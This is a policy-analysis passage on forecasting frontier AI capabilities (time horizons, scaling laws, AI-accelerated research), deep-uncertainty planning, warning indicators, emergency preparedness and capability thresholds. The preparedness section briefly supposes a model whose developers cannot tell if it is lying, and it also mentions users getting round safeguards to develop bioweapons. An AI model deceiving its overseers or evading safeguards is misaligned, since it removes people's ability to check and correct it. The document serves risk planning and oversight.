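Small differences in doubling time produce very different forecasts. The table starts from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute time horizon in September 2025 and keeps the success rate and token cap the same.

| Doubling time | Condition | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | Progress returns to the rate estimated in November 2025 | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours | 17 hours |
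| 5.7 months | Progress follows Lyptus's rate since 2024 | 1.1 hours | 4.9 hours | 91 hours |
| 4.7 months | The UK AISI's rate since late 2024 continues | 1.6 hours | 9.2 hours | 316 hours |

After one year, the fastest rate gives a forecast length about twice that of the slowest. The ratio grows to more than four after two years and nearly 19 after four. This method is therefore useful only up to about two years ahead, unless the group has separate evidence on which rate will hold.

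When a defence takes a fixed time to build, a useful forecast is the date when models will reach a given level. Going from a 16-minute horizon to a 20-hour one takes 6.2 doublings, which models would complete in November 2029 at the slower rate or February 2028 at the faster one. A three-year programme that began in September 2025 would finish in September 2028, which is in time at the slower rate but too late at the faster one.

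A written forecast made in February 2026 might read:

If progress continues at a rate between the group's two estimates, the best models in September 2027 will have an 80 per cent success rate on cyber tasks that take an expert 2 to 9 hours, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Larger budgets would raise both ends of the range. The range does not account for a new training method. The group will revise it if two models in a row fall outside it.

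Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have brought the last sentence into effect within months. That sentence matters because "2 to 9 hours" comes from two assumptions and is not a 90 per cent range. The calculation doesn't show how likely either assumption is. If officials need probabilities, the group can ask a panel how likely each condition is and report the answers beside the table.

Forecasters can also test which type of curve predicts best. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to early results, compared each with later results it had held back, and repeated the test with a little more data each time. On three of four measures, the best forecasts generally came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the first rising two to three times as fast. One of the measures was the logarithm of METR's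 horizon, so a straight line there means exponential growth. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The three measures cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A group should therefore be cautious about applying a doubling time from cyber tasks to laboratory biology.

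### Projecting from computing power

A forecaster who only extends a trend has no explanation for it. Scaling laws offer part of one. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, sets out, a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls in a regular way as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. For computing power, a simple version is

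loss above the minimum = constant × (computing power)^(−α)

If α is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, a tenfold increase in computing power cuts this part of the loss by 11 per cent. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth a year, computing power increases 25-fold in two years, which cuts this part of the loss by 15 per cent.

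This method is attractive because its main input, computing power, is partly visible in advance. Companies order chips and arrange electricity long before they train a model, so forecasters can often predict computing power over the next two years better than test scores.

Loss is hard to translate into ability, since no law shows at what loss a model becomes able to break into a bank. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training, but does not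 depend on reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. A forecast based on loss alone could therefore miss about half the progress, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models.

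Pretraining, too, depends on more than chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made computing power 12 times as effective, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training methods. The proportions may differ for frontier training runs, which are far larger. A forecaster who counts only chips would miss both kinds of gain, and outsiders can see a new data centre much more easily than a better dataset.

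Some forecasters have used computing power to predict when AI will match people at most intellectual work. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the best known, estimated when developers could afford as much computing as a brain performs, and gave a median date of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that later analyses using the same kind of model with newer trends arrive at about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, so such models are better for finding which assumptions matter than for choosing a date.

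### When AI helps to build AI

Unlike the two methods above, causal models account for AI changing the speed of its own development. Cotra, now at METR, asks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much more productive researchers must be if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress.

AI progress comes from more computing power and from using it more efficiently. Suppose that each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from efficiency, so researchers must find improvements three times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, and widens this to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole speed-up.

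Researchers also need chips for experiments. In the simplest version of the model, labour and chips matter equally:

speed of research = √(research labour × chips for experiments)

If the number of chips grows no faster than before, doubling or tripling the speed of progress takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the increase needed today at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

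The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and chips matter equally. Tripling the speed takes 39 times as much labour if labour has an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and about five times as much if the exponent is 0.7. The match between tenfold and twelvefold is also weak support, because people judge their own productivity poorly. METR (2026) noted in July that self-reports from two other sources gave fourfold and twofold gains, and that both urged great caution. A proper experiment would compare researchers with and without AI, but METR thinks it would be very difficult to get an accurate answer this way. METR's February progress report found that its own data suggest recent models speed up software developers, whereas those of early 2025 slowed experienced ones down. METR (2026) also reported trouble with the trial method itself.

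*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a feedback loop through which faster research could lead to still faster research. Better models supply more research labour, which produces more research, which produces better models. Suppose each improvement leads to a further one that is *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.5, the total gain is twice the first improvement, and if *r* is 0.9, it is ten times. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains continue until something outside the loop stops them. A modest error in estimating *r* can therefore lead to a forecast of a small speed-up instead of an explosive one, or the reverse. Davidson thinks recent evidence rules out an early shortage of chips for experiments but not a later one.

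An eight-parameter model in METR's *Notes* predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, according to IFP, an American think tank. They know more about their unreleased models than outsiders do, but they also benefit if investors believe them.

### Has the trend already broken?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-back sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the record and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards,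 about seven times as fast.

Under a scaling law, steady growth in computing power produces smaller and smaller falls in loss, so an acceleration needs another explanation. AI may have helped OpenAI's researchers, but gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. This fits the record, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Such a catch-up would end once OpenAI had used up its backlog of research.

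The break might also be partly a measurement artifact, because the sample of code is small. Two capability indices do not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. For now, the record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026, but much weaker evidence that every kind of ability will now improve seven times as fast.

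The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. The team tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

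According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outsiders cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. A government group with the power to see that evidence could help a great deal by checking the reasoning.

Other evidence suggests no general speed-up. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not accelerated significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and that people still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes. In late November, however, its chief called AI's help in building AI a major factor in recent gains. Epoch AI says that growth in its index, which combines many benchmarks, sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, but IFP notes that it had not accelerated further as of August 2026.

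The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of short posts begun in 2024), offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. AI agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's speedup, so if Anthropic's had the same cause, AI assistance need not have contributed much to it.

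The indices may also disagree because they measure different things. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the top end of Epoch AI's index. Todd gives more weight to Anthropic's index because coding matters more for speeding up AI research.

Future data should help to distinguish between the two accounts. If Anthropic simply adopted a better training method later than OpenAI, its progress should settle at the new, faster rate. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the rate should keep rising. Until the answer is clear, a group can prepare one forecast with a constant doubling time and another with a shrinking one. Suppose the doubling time starts at 4.7 months and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before (an invented rate). In two years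 the horizon would then double about 6.8 times instead of 5.1, and grow from 16 minutes to about 29 hours instead of 9.

### Gaps in the field

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues call the infrastructure for forecasting AI capabilities immature. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Few long-range forecasts have come due, so nobody knows which methods are well calibrated. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, because AI models reach the top scores or have been trained on the questions. Nobody has systematically and independently replicated the most influential forecasting models based on computing power.

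The review recommends that bodies outside the companies keep writing new tests and hold some of them back, and that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. A government group can meet both recommendations, and the UK AISI already writes its own tests. Annual reports would be too slow if progress is fast, so the review also recommends tracking several indicators continuously.

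The hardest gap to fill is information about what happens inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI research done by AI the most relevant early sign of a rapid jump in capability, but only the developers can measure it well. Any single developer may hesitate to publish a figure that could alarm regulators or help competitors. The review suggests that the industry agree on a common reporting format or that government arrange one. Even a confidential quarterly figure would help a forecasting group decide whether to assume constant or shrinking doubling times.

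The review also criticises forecasts that are not tied to any decision. A forecast of a 20 per cent chance of some capability by 2028 does not help an official who wants to know whether tighter chip controls would change that chance. Forecasters should therefore estimate the outcome with and without each policy under consideration.

### What rivals will have

Testers cannot run a rival state's unreleased models, so forecasters start from what they can observe, mainly chips, data centres and public releases.

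A country's stock of AI chips comes from its own factories, legal imports and smuggling, and its companies can also rent computing power abroad. Analysts can use electricity supply to check their estimates of chip numbers. To take invented figures, a site with a 150-megawatt supply can run at most 100,000 chips if each chip, with its cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts. Analysts then have to judge how good the chips are and what share of them a developer could devote to training one model.

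The next step turns a gap in computing power into a delay:

delay in years = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth)

Suppose the leader has ten times as much computing power as its rival, and both increase it fivefold each year. The rival reaches the leader's present level in 17 months. But if the rival also learns of new training methods as soon as the leader does, and these make computing power three times as effective each year, its effective computing power grows fifteenfold a year and the delay falls to ten months. How quickly training methods spread can therefore matter as much as how many chips cross the border.

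Public releases provide a separate estimate of how far a rival is behind. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, and Lyptus found that open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months on cyber tasks. If the delay estimated from releases is shorter than the one estimated from chips, the rival may have more chips than analysts thought, use them better, or have trained its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Tighter chip controls would slow a rival less if it relies on distillation than if it relies on its own training runs.

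The same delay also leaves a model further behind when progress is faster. If time horizons double every 8 months, a model 8 months behind has half the leader's time horizon. If they double every 4.7 months, it has less than a third.

A rival's public releases show only the minimum it can do, since a state may keep its best model for its intelligence services. A company may also tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, making the model look closer to the frontier than it is. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies collect and analyse more information on foreign AI, and develop their own ways to monitor computing power abroad. It also wants the Commerce Department to track where American chips are sold.

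The group can then give a range of dates, each with its condition. This example asks when a rival will match the leader's ability of December 2026, using the invented tenfold gap:

| Condition | Date |
| --- | --- |
| The rival steals the leader's model | As soon as the theft succeeds |
| The rival stays eight months behind, as DeepSeek V4 Pro was | August 2027 |
| The rival has a tenth of the computing power but learns new methods at once | October 2027 |
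| The rival has a tenth of the computing power and its methods lag equally | May 2028 |

The likelihood in the first row depends on how well the leading companies protect their servers, which a government can inspect within its own borders. Chip counts and release dates do not help estimate it.

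## Planning for futures that cannot be given a probability

Testing models, questioning experts and extrapolating trends may still not produce a usable probability for important events, such as AI sharply speeding up its own development or a rival stealing a leading model. When officials have to decide without one, they can look for a plan that works tolerably well in many different futures rather than the plan that is best in the most likely future.

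### Recognising deep uncertainty

Uncertainty is deep when the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) defines it similarly, in terms of the links between actions, consequences and probabilities. AI gives rise to all three kinds of disagreement. Researchers disagree about how much AI helps to build better AI. After months of debate in the 2022 tournament, the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction still differed nearly eightfold. Sarma and colleagues point out that two people who accept the same forecast may make different decisions because they weigh security against innovation differently.

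Uncertainty is not deep just because estimates vary widely. Take the three invented experts from earlier, who put the yearly chance of a £10 billion attack at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, and suppose a measure would certainly prevent the attack for a year. The measure is worth buying if the chance of an attack is higher than the measure's cost divided by £10 billion.

| Cost of the measure (invented) | Worth buying if the chance exceeds | Experts whose estimates support it |
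| --- | --- | --- |
| £5 million | 0.05% | All three |
| £200 million | 2% | One |
| £2 billion | 20% | None |

The disagreement affects only the £200 million decision. A group can therefore check for deep uncertainty one decision at a time. It works out the probability at which the choice would change, then checks whether credible estimates fall on both sides of it. If they do, the experts should share their evidence and answer again. If they still disagree, and no test could settle it before the deadline, averaging their answers would only hide the disagreement.

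### Scenario sets

A scenario set is a small number of contrasting, internally consistent descriptions of the future. Assessors can use scenarios to test plans as well as to discover risks. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios. They differ only in how fast the most capable AI improves up to 2030. Bengio and colleagues included all four in the *International AI Safety Report*.

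| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | How it comes about | Historical parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Current methods reach their limits, or investment collapses | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days | Larger models still bring gains, but smaller ones | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
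| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Computing power, data and methods keep improving | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Most or all intellectual work, at human level or above | AI increasingly helps to develop AI | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The team used published research, interviews with nine AI experts and projections of existing trends. It scored the AI in each scenario on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. Leading systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine in late 2024. In the scenario where progress accelerates, AI reaches 4 on the two physical abilities and 5 on the other seven. The main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at the same relative rates, so the paper adds variants in which they do not. In one, AI gets better at coding and mathematics but cannot combine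 tasks to reach a larger goal.

Hobbs and colleagues gave these scenarios no probabilities and judged that the evidence could not exclude any of them. The experts they consulted expected something like the two middle scenarios but thought a much wider range was plausible. Giving each of the four scenarios a 25 per cent chance would add a claim that the analysis does not make.

One of the four scenarios is already out of date. For "progress stalls", the team assumed that AI would level off at twice its 2025 time horizon, so that in mid-2030 it could complete four-hour software tasks with a 50 per cent success rate. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), METR's figure was already 12 hours by February 2026, the month the team published its paper. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the team assumed.

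The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, used more axes. For its original set of scenarios in 2023, it chose five factors that were both important and highly uncertain. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition has six factors: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation.

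Using several axes can distinguish futures that would look the same on a single axis. In two of the British scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI is equally capable in 2030. Defenders generally keep pace with attackers in Slow Burn, but fall behind in Open Frontier, where open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. On the OECD's axis, both futures would count as slow progress. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, uses fewer axes than the British scenarios but more than the OECD. Its two main axes are how fast AI progresses and whether one actor or several control it.

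The British scenarios leave out UK government action so that departments can test their own policies against them. Officials ask whether a plan still works in each future, where it fails, and what they would need to monitor to tell which future was approaching. The Department of Health and Social Care used three of the five scenarios and assumed highly capable AI throughout. This is a demanding test of whether the health service is ready, but it cannot show how much money a plan would waste if AI progress slowed.

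### Robust decision making

In a conventional analysis, people first agree on probabilities and then rank the options. Robust decision making starts with the options and looks for the conditions in which each one fails. People who disagree about the future may then still agree on a plan. RAND uses the method for water supply, energy and coastal protection. It has four steps:

1. List the options, the goals and the uncertain factors, and build a model that links them.
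2. Run every option through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of those factors.
3. Search the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes.
4. Revise the options to cope with those conditions, often by adding a sign to watch for and a step to take if it appears, then run the model again.

Suppose a government begins a 24-month programme to rebuild hospital networks. AI models will be able to break into the old networks once their time horizon has doubled four times, and criminals will gain that ability when open-weight models catch up. The programme is too late if

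4 × doubling time + catch-up time < 24 months

A computer tries doubling times spread evenly from three to nine months, and catch-up times from four to seven months, the range that the UK AISI found for two Chinese models. (The other figures are invented.) The programme is late in 27 per cent of these futures. This is not the probability of failure, because nobody has argued that all the combinations are equally likely. The more useful result is that the programme is always late if the doubling time is below 4.25 months and never late if it is above five. In between, the result depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

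The planners then revise the programme so that the hospitals handling most emergencies are finished after 15 months and the rest still after 24. The earliest danger in any simulated future comes after 16 months, so the main hospitals are ready in time in all of them. But a colleague whose job is to find flaws in the plan points out that criminals might steal a closed model, which would cut the catch-up time to zero. In that case, even the main hospitals are late if the doubling time is below 3.75 months. The planners could respond by preparing hospitals to run offline and watching for signs of theft.

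As the example shows, a computer can vary only the factors that somebody has put in the model. Real studies include many more than two factors. An early study compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology across 1,611 futures, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs, and found that combining them held up well.

### Choosing by regret

An option's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best option for that future. In this invented example, each cell shows the total cost in billions of pounds, including damage from attacks, with the regret in brackets. The expected cost is the average across the three futures, weighted by their assumed probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 per cent.

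| Option | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Worst regret | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0 (0) | 4 (1) | 20 (14) | 14 | 2.0 |
| Protect the main hospitals first | 2 (2) | 3 (0) | 9 (3) | 3 | 2.6 |
| Rebuild everything at once | 6 (6) | 6 (3) | 6 (0) | 6 | 6.0 |

An official who wants the best expected result should wait. One who wants to minimise the worst regret should protect the main hospitals first. A very cautious official, who compares only the highest possible cost of each option, should rebuild everything, because that never costs more than £6 billion.

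The expected result depends on probabilities that the parties may dispute. Protecting the main hospitals costs less on average than waiting if the chance of acceleration is above about 10 per cent, assuming the other two futures keep their relative odds. The parties can then argue about whether the chance is above 10 per cent, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

Minimising the worst regret needs no probabilities, but adding an option that nobody should choose can change which of the other options comes out best. Suppose a defence run by AI would cost £10 billion if progress slows or continues, because the models would not be good enough, but only £1 billion if it accelerates. Its worst regret is £10 billion, so nobody should choose it. But adding it to the list raises the worst regret of protecting the main hospitals from £3 billion to £8 billion, and rebuilding everything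 now becomes the option with the smallest worst regret. Analysts should therefore check whether the choice stays the same when they add or remove options. Many prefer a looser rule and pick the option whose regret stays acceptable in the largest number of futures.

### Exercises and wargames

Governments can use tabletop exercises and wargames to explore how officials would behave in a crisis, which a computer model cannot show. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an unfolding event, taking the roles they would have in a real one. A wargame adds opponents whose moves affect one another.

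In June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours practising how to share information and coordinate a response to a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system. CISA held a second exercise that September and used both to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. The playbook contains little about how well the participants performed.

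An exercise on loss of control would be harder. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a company whose new model speeds up its AI research tenfold. The model behaves helpfully, but the company's testers do not believe they could tell if it were lying. Some employees are alarmed and do not know which official to contact. The company fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it if it stops. Real officials and company staff could play these roles to test how long the warning takes to reach someone with the authority to act. The exercise would be worthwhile even if it showed only that none of the participants knew who that person was.

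One game is not evidence that an event is likely. The designers chose the starting point, and different players, or the same players a week later, might have taken another path. Players also know that nobody will die. A game that ends in a blackout shows that these players could reach one from that starting point, and the steps they took are worth studying. Repeated games with different teams can support comparisons, as in the 2024 RAND exercise that had teams plan biological attacks with and without a language model. Even then, the results describe how players behave in the game and cannot be used to estimate how often the situation will arise.

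### Indicators and warning

Intelligence agencies have long prepared for surprise attacks by deciding in advance which signs to look for. An indicator is an observable sign, chosen beforehand, that a particular future is approaching. Analysts take each scenario, work out what would have to happen first, and keep the signs that would appear in that future but not in the others. Higher benchmark scores are a poor indicator because they would appear in almost every future. Each sign then needs somebody to watch for it and a response that is ready to use, as in these invented entries:

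| Sign | Future it points to | Who watches | Prepared response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers report that AI does most of their research | Progress accelerates | The official who interviews developers' staff | Ministers meet within a week to decide whether to speed up the hospital programme |
| New open-weight models do as well as closed ones on cyber ranges | Open Frontier | The testing team | Warn hospitals and banks, and help them fix the most serious flaws |
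| An intruder reaches the servers that hold a leading model | Theft | The intelligence liaison officer | Hospitals prepare to run offline |
| Several leading companies cancel data centres | Progress slows | An economist | Review whether to postpone the second phase of the hospital programme |

The last row matters because a list that contains only alarming signs can never tell a government to spend less.

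Sarma and colleagues suggest watching five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the share of AI research done by AI, economic effects, spending on computing power, and abilities that affect national security. In early 2026, they wrote that models had only limited ability to carry out complex national-security operations on their own. Later results on the Zero Energy range show that this has since changed.

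They also advise against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has passed many milestones without any dramatic change in policy, and people dispute what each one means at the time. Wasil and colleagues, by contrast, suggest "red lines" or triggers that specify when an emergency plan starts. A government can combine the two approaches by having indicators automatically trigger a meeting, where officials choose the response. Cheap steps that are easy to reverse, such as extra monitoring, can also be automatic.

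False alarms are unavoidable when the feared event is rare. To use invented figures, suppose a sign appears in 90 per cent of the months in which a dangerous development is under way, and in 5 per cent of other months. If such a development is under way in one month in 100, only about 15 per cent of alarms are real. Requiring a second, independent sign of the same quality raises that to 77 per cent, but it also raises the share of real cases missed from 10 per cent to 19 per cent.

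Under deep uncertainty, nobody knows the base rate. If it is one month in ten, a single warning sign is correct 67 per cent of the time, but if it is one month in 1,000, the sign is correct only 2 per cent of the time. The first response to a single sign should therefore be worth doing even if 98 alarms in 100 are false. Phoning the developer would be, but shutting down a model that hospitals rely on probably would not.

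False alarms can also lead people to ignore real warnings. In spring 1973, Israel partly mobilised in response to Egyptian military preparations, at great expense, and no attack came. When similar preparations began that autumn, military intelligence again judged war unlikely, and Israel ordered a general mobilisation only hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. In a less dramatic example from AI, OpenAI's o3 passed the virology test that was supposed to signal a greater risk of an epidemic, but a later panel's estimate of that risk was no higher.

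A group can make its warnings harder to ignore by sending each one to a named official, who must record within a set time what they will do and why. The official may reasonably decide to do nothing. The group can use these records to count its false alarms and missed events, and drop warning signs that perform badly.

### Emergency preparedness

A warning is of little use if the response takes months to organise. Wasil and colleagues examined three emergencies: loss of control, the theft of a powerful model, and users getting round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They asked how the US government would detect each one, what it could do, and where the gaps were. They noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not include AI risks. Their proposals include regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people who can recognise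 an AI emergency, inspectors based inside companies as in the nuclear industry, written plans for specific emergencies, and regular drills.

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers divide the necessary work into situational awareness, the ability to change policy quickly, and incident response. They want contingency plans for AI risks, exercises that bring together government, companies and non-profit organisations, and a review after every serious incident. They also recommend preparing a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. This suits an uncertain future because drafting a rule takes few resources, and the government need not impose it unless companies stop cooperating.

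The proposals differ in how much their usefulness depends on how AI develops. A hotline, a contact list and a practised emergency plan are cheap, and would be useful even if AI progress stalled, since existing models have already broken into real companies. Resident inspectors cost more and need a right of entry, which the voluntary American framework does not provide. Protection against theft has to be in place before a model exists, because no emergency plan can recover a stolen copy.

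### Whether these methods rule anything out

Critics can object that planning without probabilities never rules anything out. Anyone can imagine another disaster, and a planner who won't say how likely it is has no obvious reason to exclude it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that pointing to catastrophic risks can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. Overreaction also causes harm that is easy to overlook, for example through rules that only large companies can afford to follow or limits that stop defenders from using AI.

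Part of the reply is that these methods can rule out plans, as they are meant to. In the hospital example, the planners could drop the option that left every hospital until month 24, because starting with the main hospitals protected them sooner in every simulated future. Evidence can also eliminate futures, as when METR's 12-hour measurement ruled out the OECD's scenario of a four-hour plateau.

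The objection holds for planners who add futures too freely. If the regret table had no column for acceleration, waiting would have the smallest worst regret, so adding that column changes the decision even though nobody has given acceleration a probability. Whoever adds a future should have to defend it. In this case, protecting the main hospitals becomes cheaper on average than waiting once the probability of acceleration passes 10 per cent. An official who is especially anxious to avoid a £20 billion loss would set a lower threshold. If nobody will argue that acceleration is likely enough to meet the threshold, the group can leave it out of this decision and record why, along with the sign that would make them reconsider it.

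## Setting thresholds and choosing measures

Officials can act on a warning much faster if they have already agreed on a threshold, which specifies how dangerous a model must be before they step in and what they will then do. Governments and companies have based thresholds on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, and the harm it might cause.

### Computing power or capability

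The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The American Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set reporting thresholds at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. A developer knows how many operations training will take before it starts, and regulators can apply the threshold without agreeing on what counts as dangerous.

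Computing power is a good way to choose which models to test, but a poor basis for restricting them. Developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing power, so a fixed limit lets through more capable models every year. If the gains that Patel and Han measured from better data and better methods multiply, a model trained in 2025 needed about a forty-fourth of the computing power of an equally good one trained in 2019.

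Most developers set their thresholds on capability, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the elements shared by 12 company policies. OpenAI has two levels for cybersecurity, "High" and, above it, "Critical". A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra is at the "Critical" level.

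Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

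Company thresholds are hard to compare. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording of these thresholds as of January 2026. The table applies four of them to one result, the success of OpenAI's models on the Zero Energy range.

| Threshold | Does the result cross it? |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI "High": automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Probably |
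| Meta: takes over a fully patched, well-protected company network, far more cheaply than criminals' services | Unclear, because the software lacked recent updates |
| Anthropic: greatly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks, such as extensive intrusions that are hard to detect | Unclear, because nobody responded to alarms |
| Magic: cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold | Unclear, because nobody measured the cost without the model |

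Jackson and colleagues also object to words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which companies rarely define, and to yes-or-no cut-offs for something as uncertain as risk. Many policies don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. OpenAI's 2023 draft included a number that testers could check, a doubling of an operator's productivity on key tasks, but the company later removed it.

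Developers can also change their own rules. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have the federal government set the levels instead. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards, and federal examiners based inside the companies would check them.

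The proposal is modeled on nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for pathogens. These are sensible precedents because both match the strictness of the controls to the danger of the material. But an inspector can weigh plutonium, and a known pathogen's danger doesn't change from day to day, whereas an AI model can do much more with better tools or a larger token budget. An AI hazard level would therefore have to specify the test conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a related problem with another proposed federal framework, whose main requirements rely on evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist.

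### Deciding how much risk to accept

A threshold on harm directly specifies what counts as dangerous, whereas with a capability threshold it is unclear why the limit is set at that level and not at one twice as high. According to Jackson and colleagues, xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Anthropic's draft federal bill would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Both thresholds specify severity, but a usable limit also needs a probability, because almost any capable model has some tiny chance of contributing to a billion-dollar loss.

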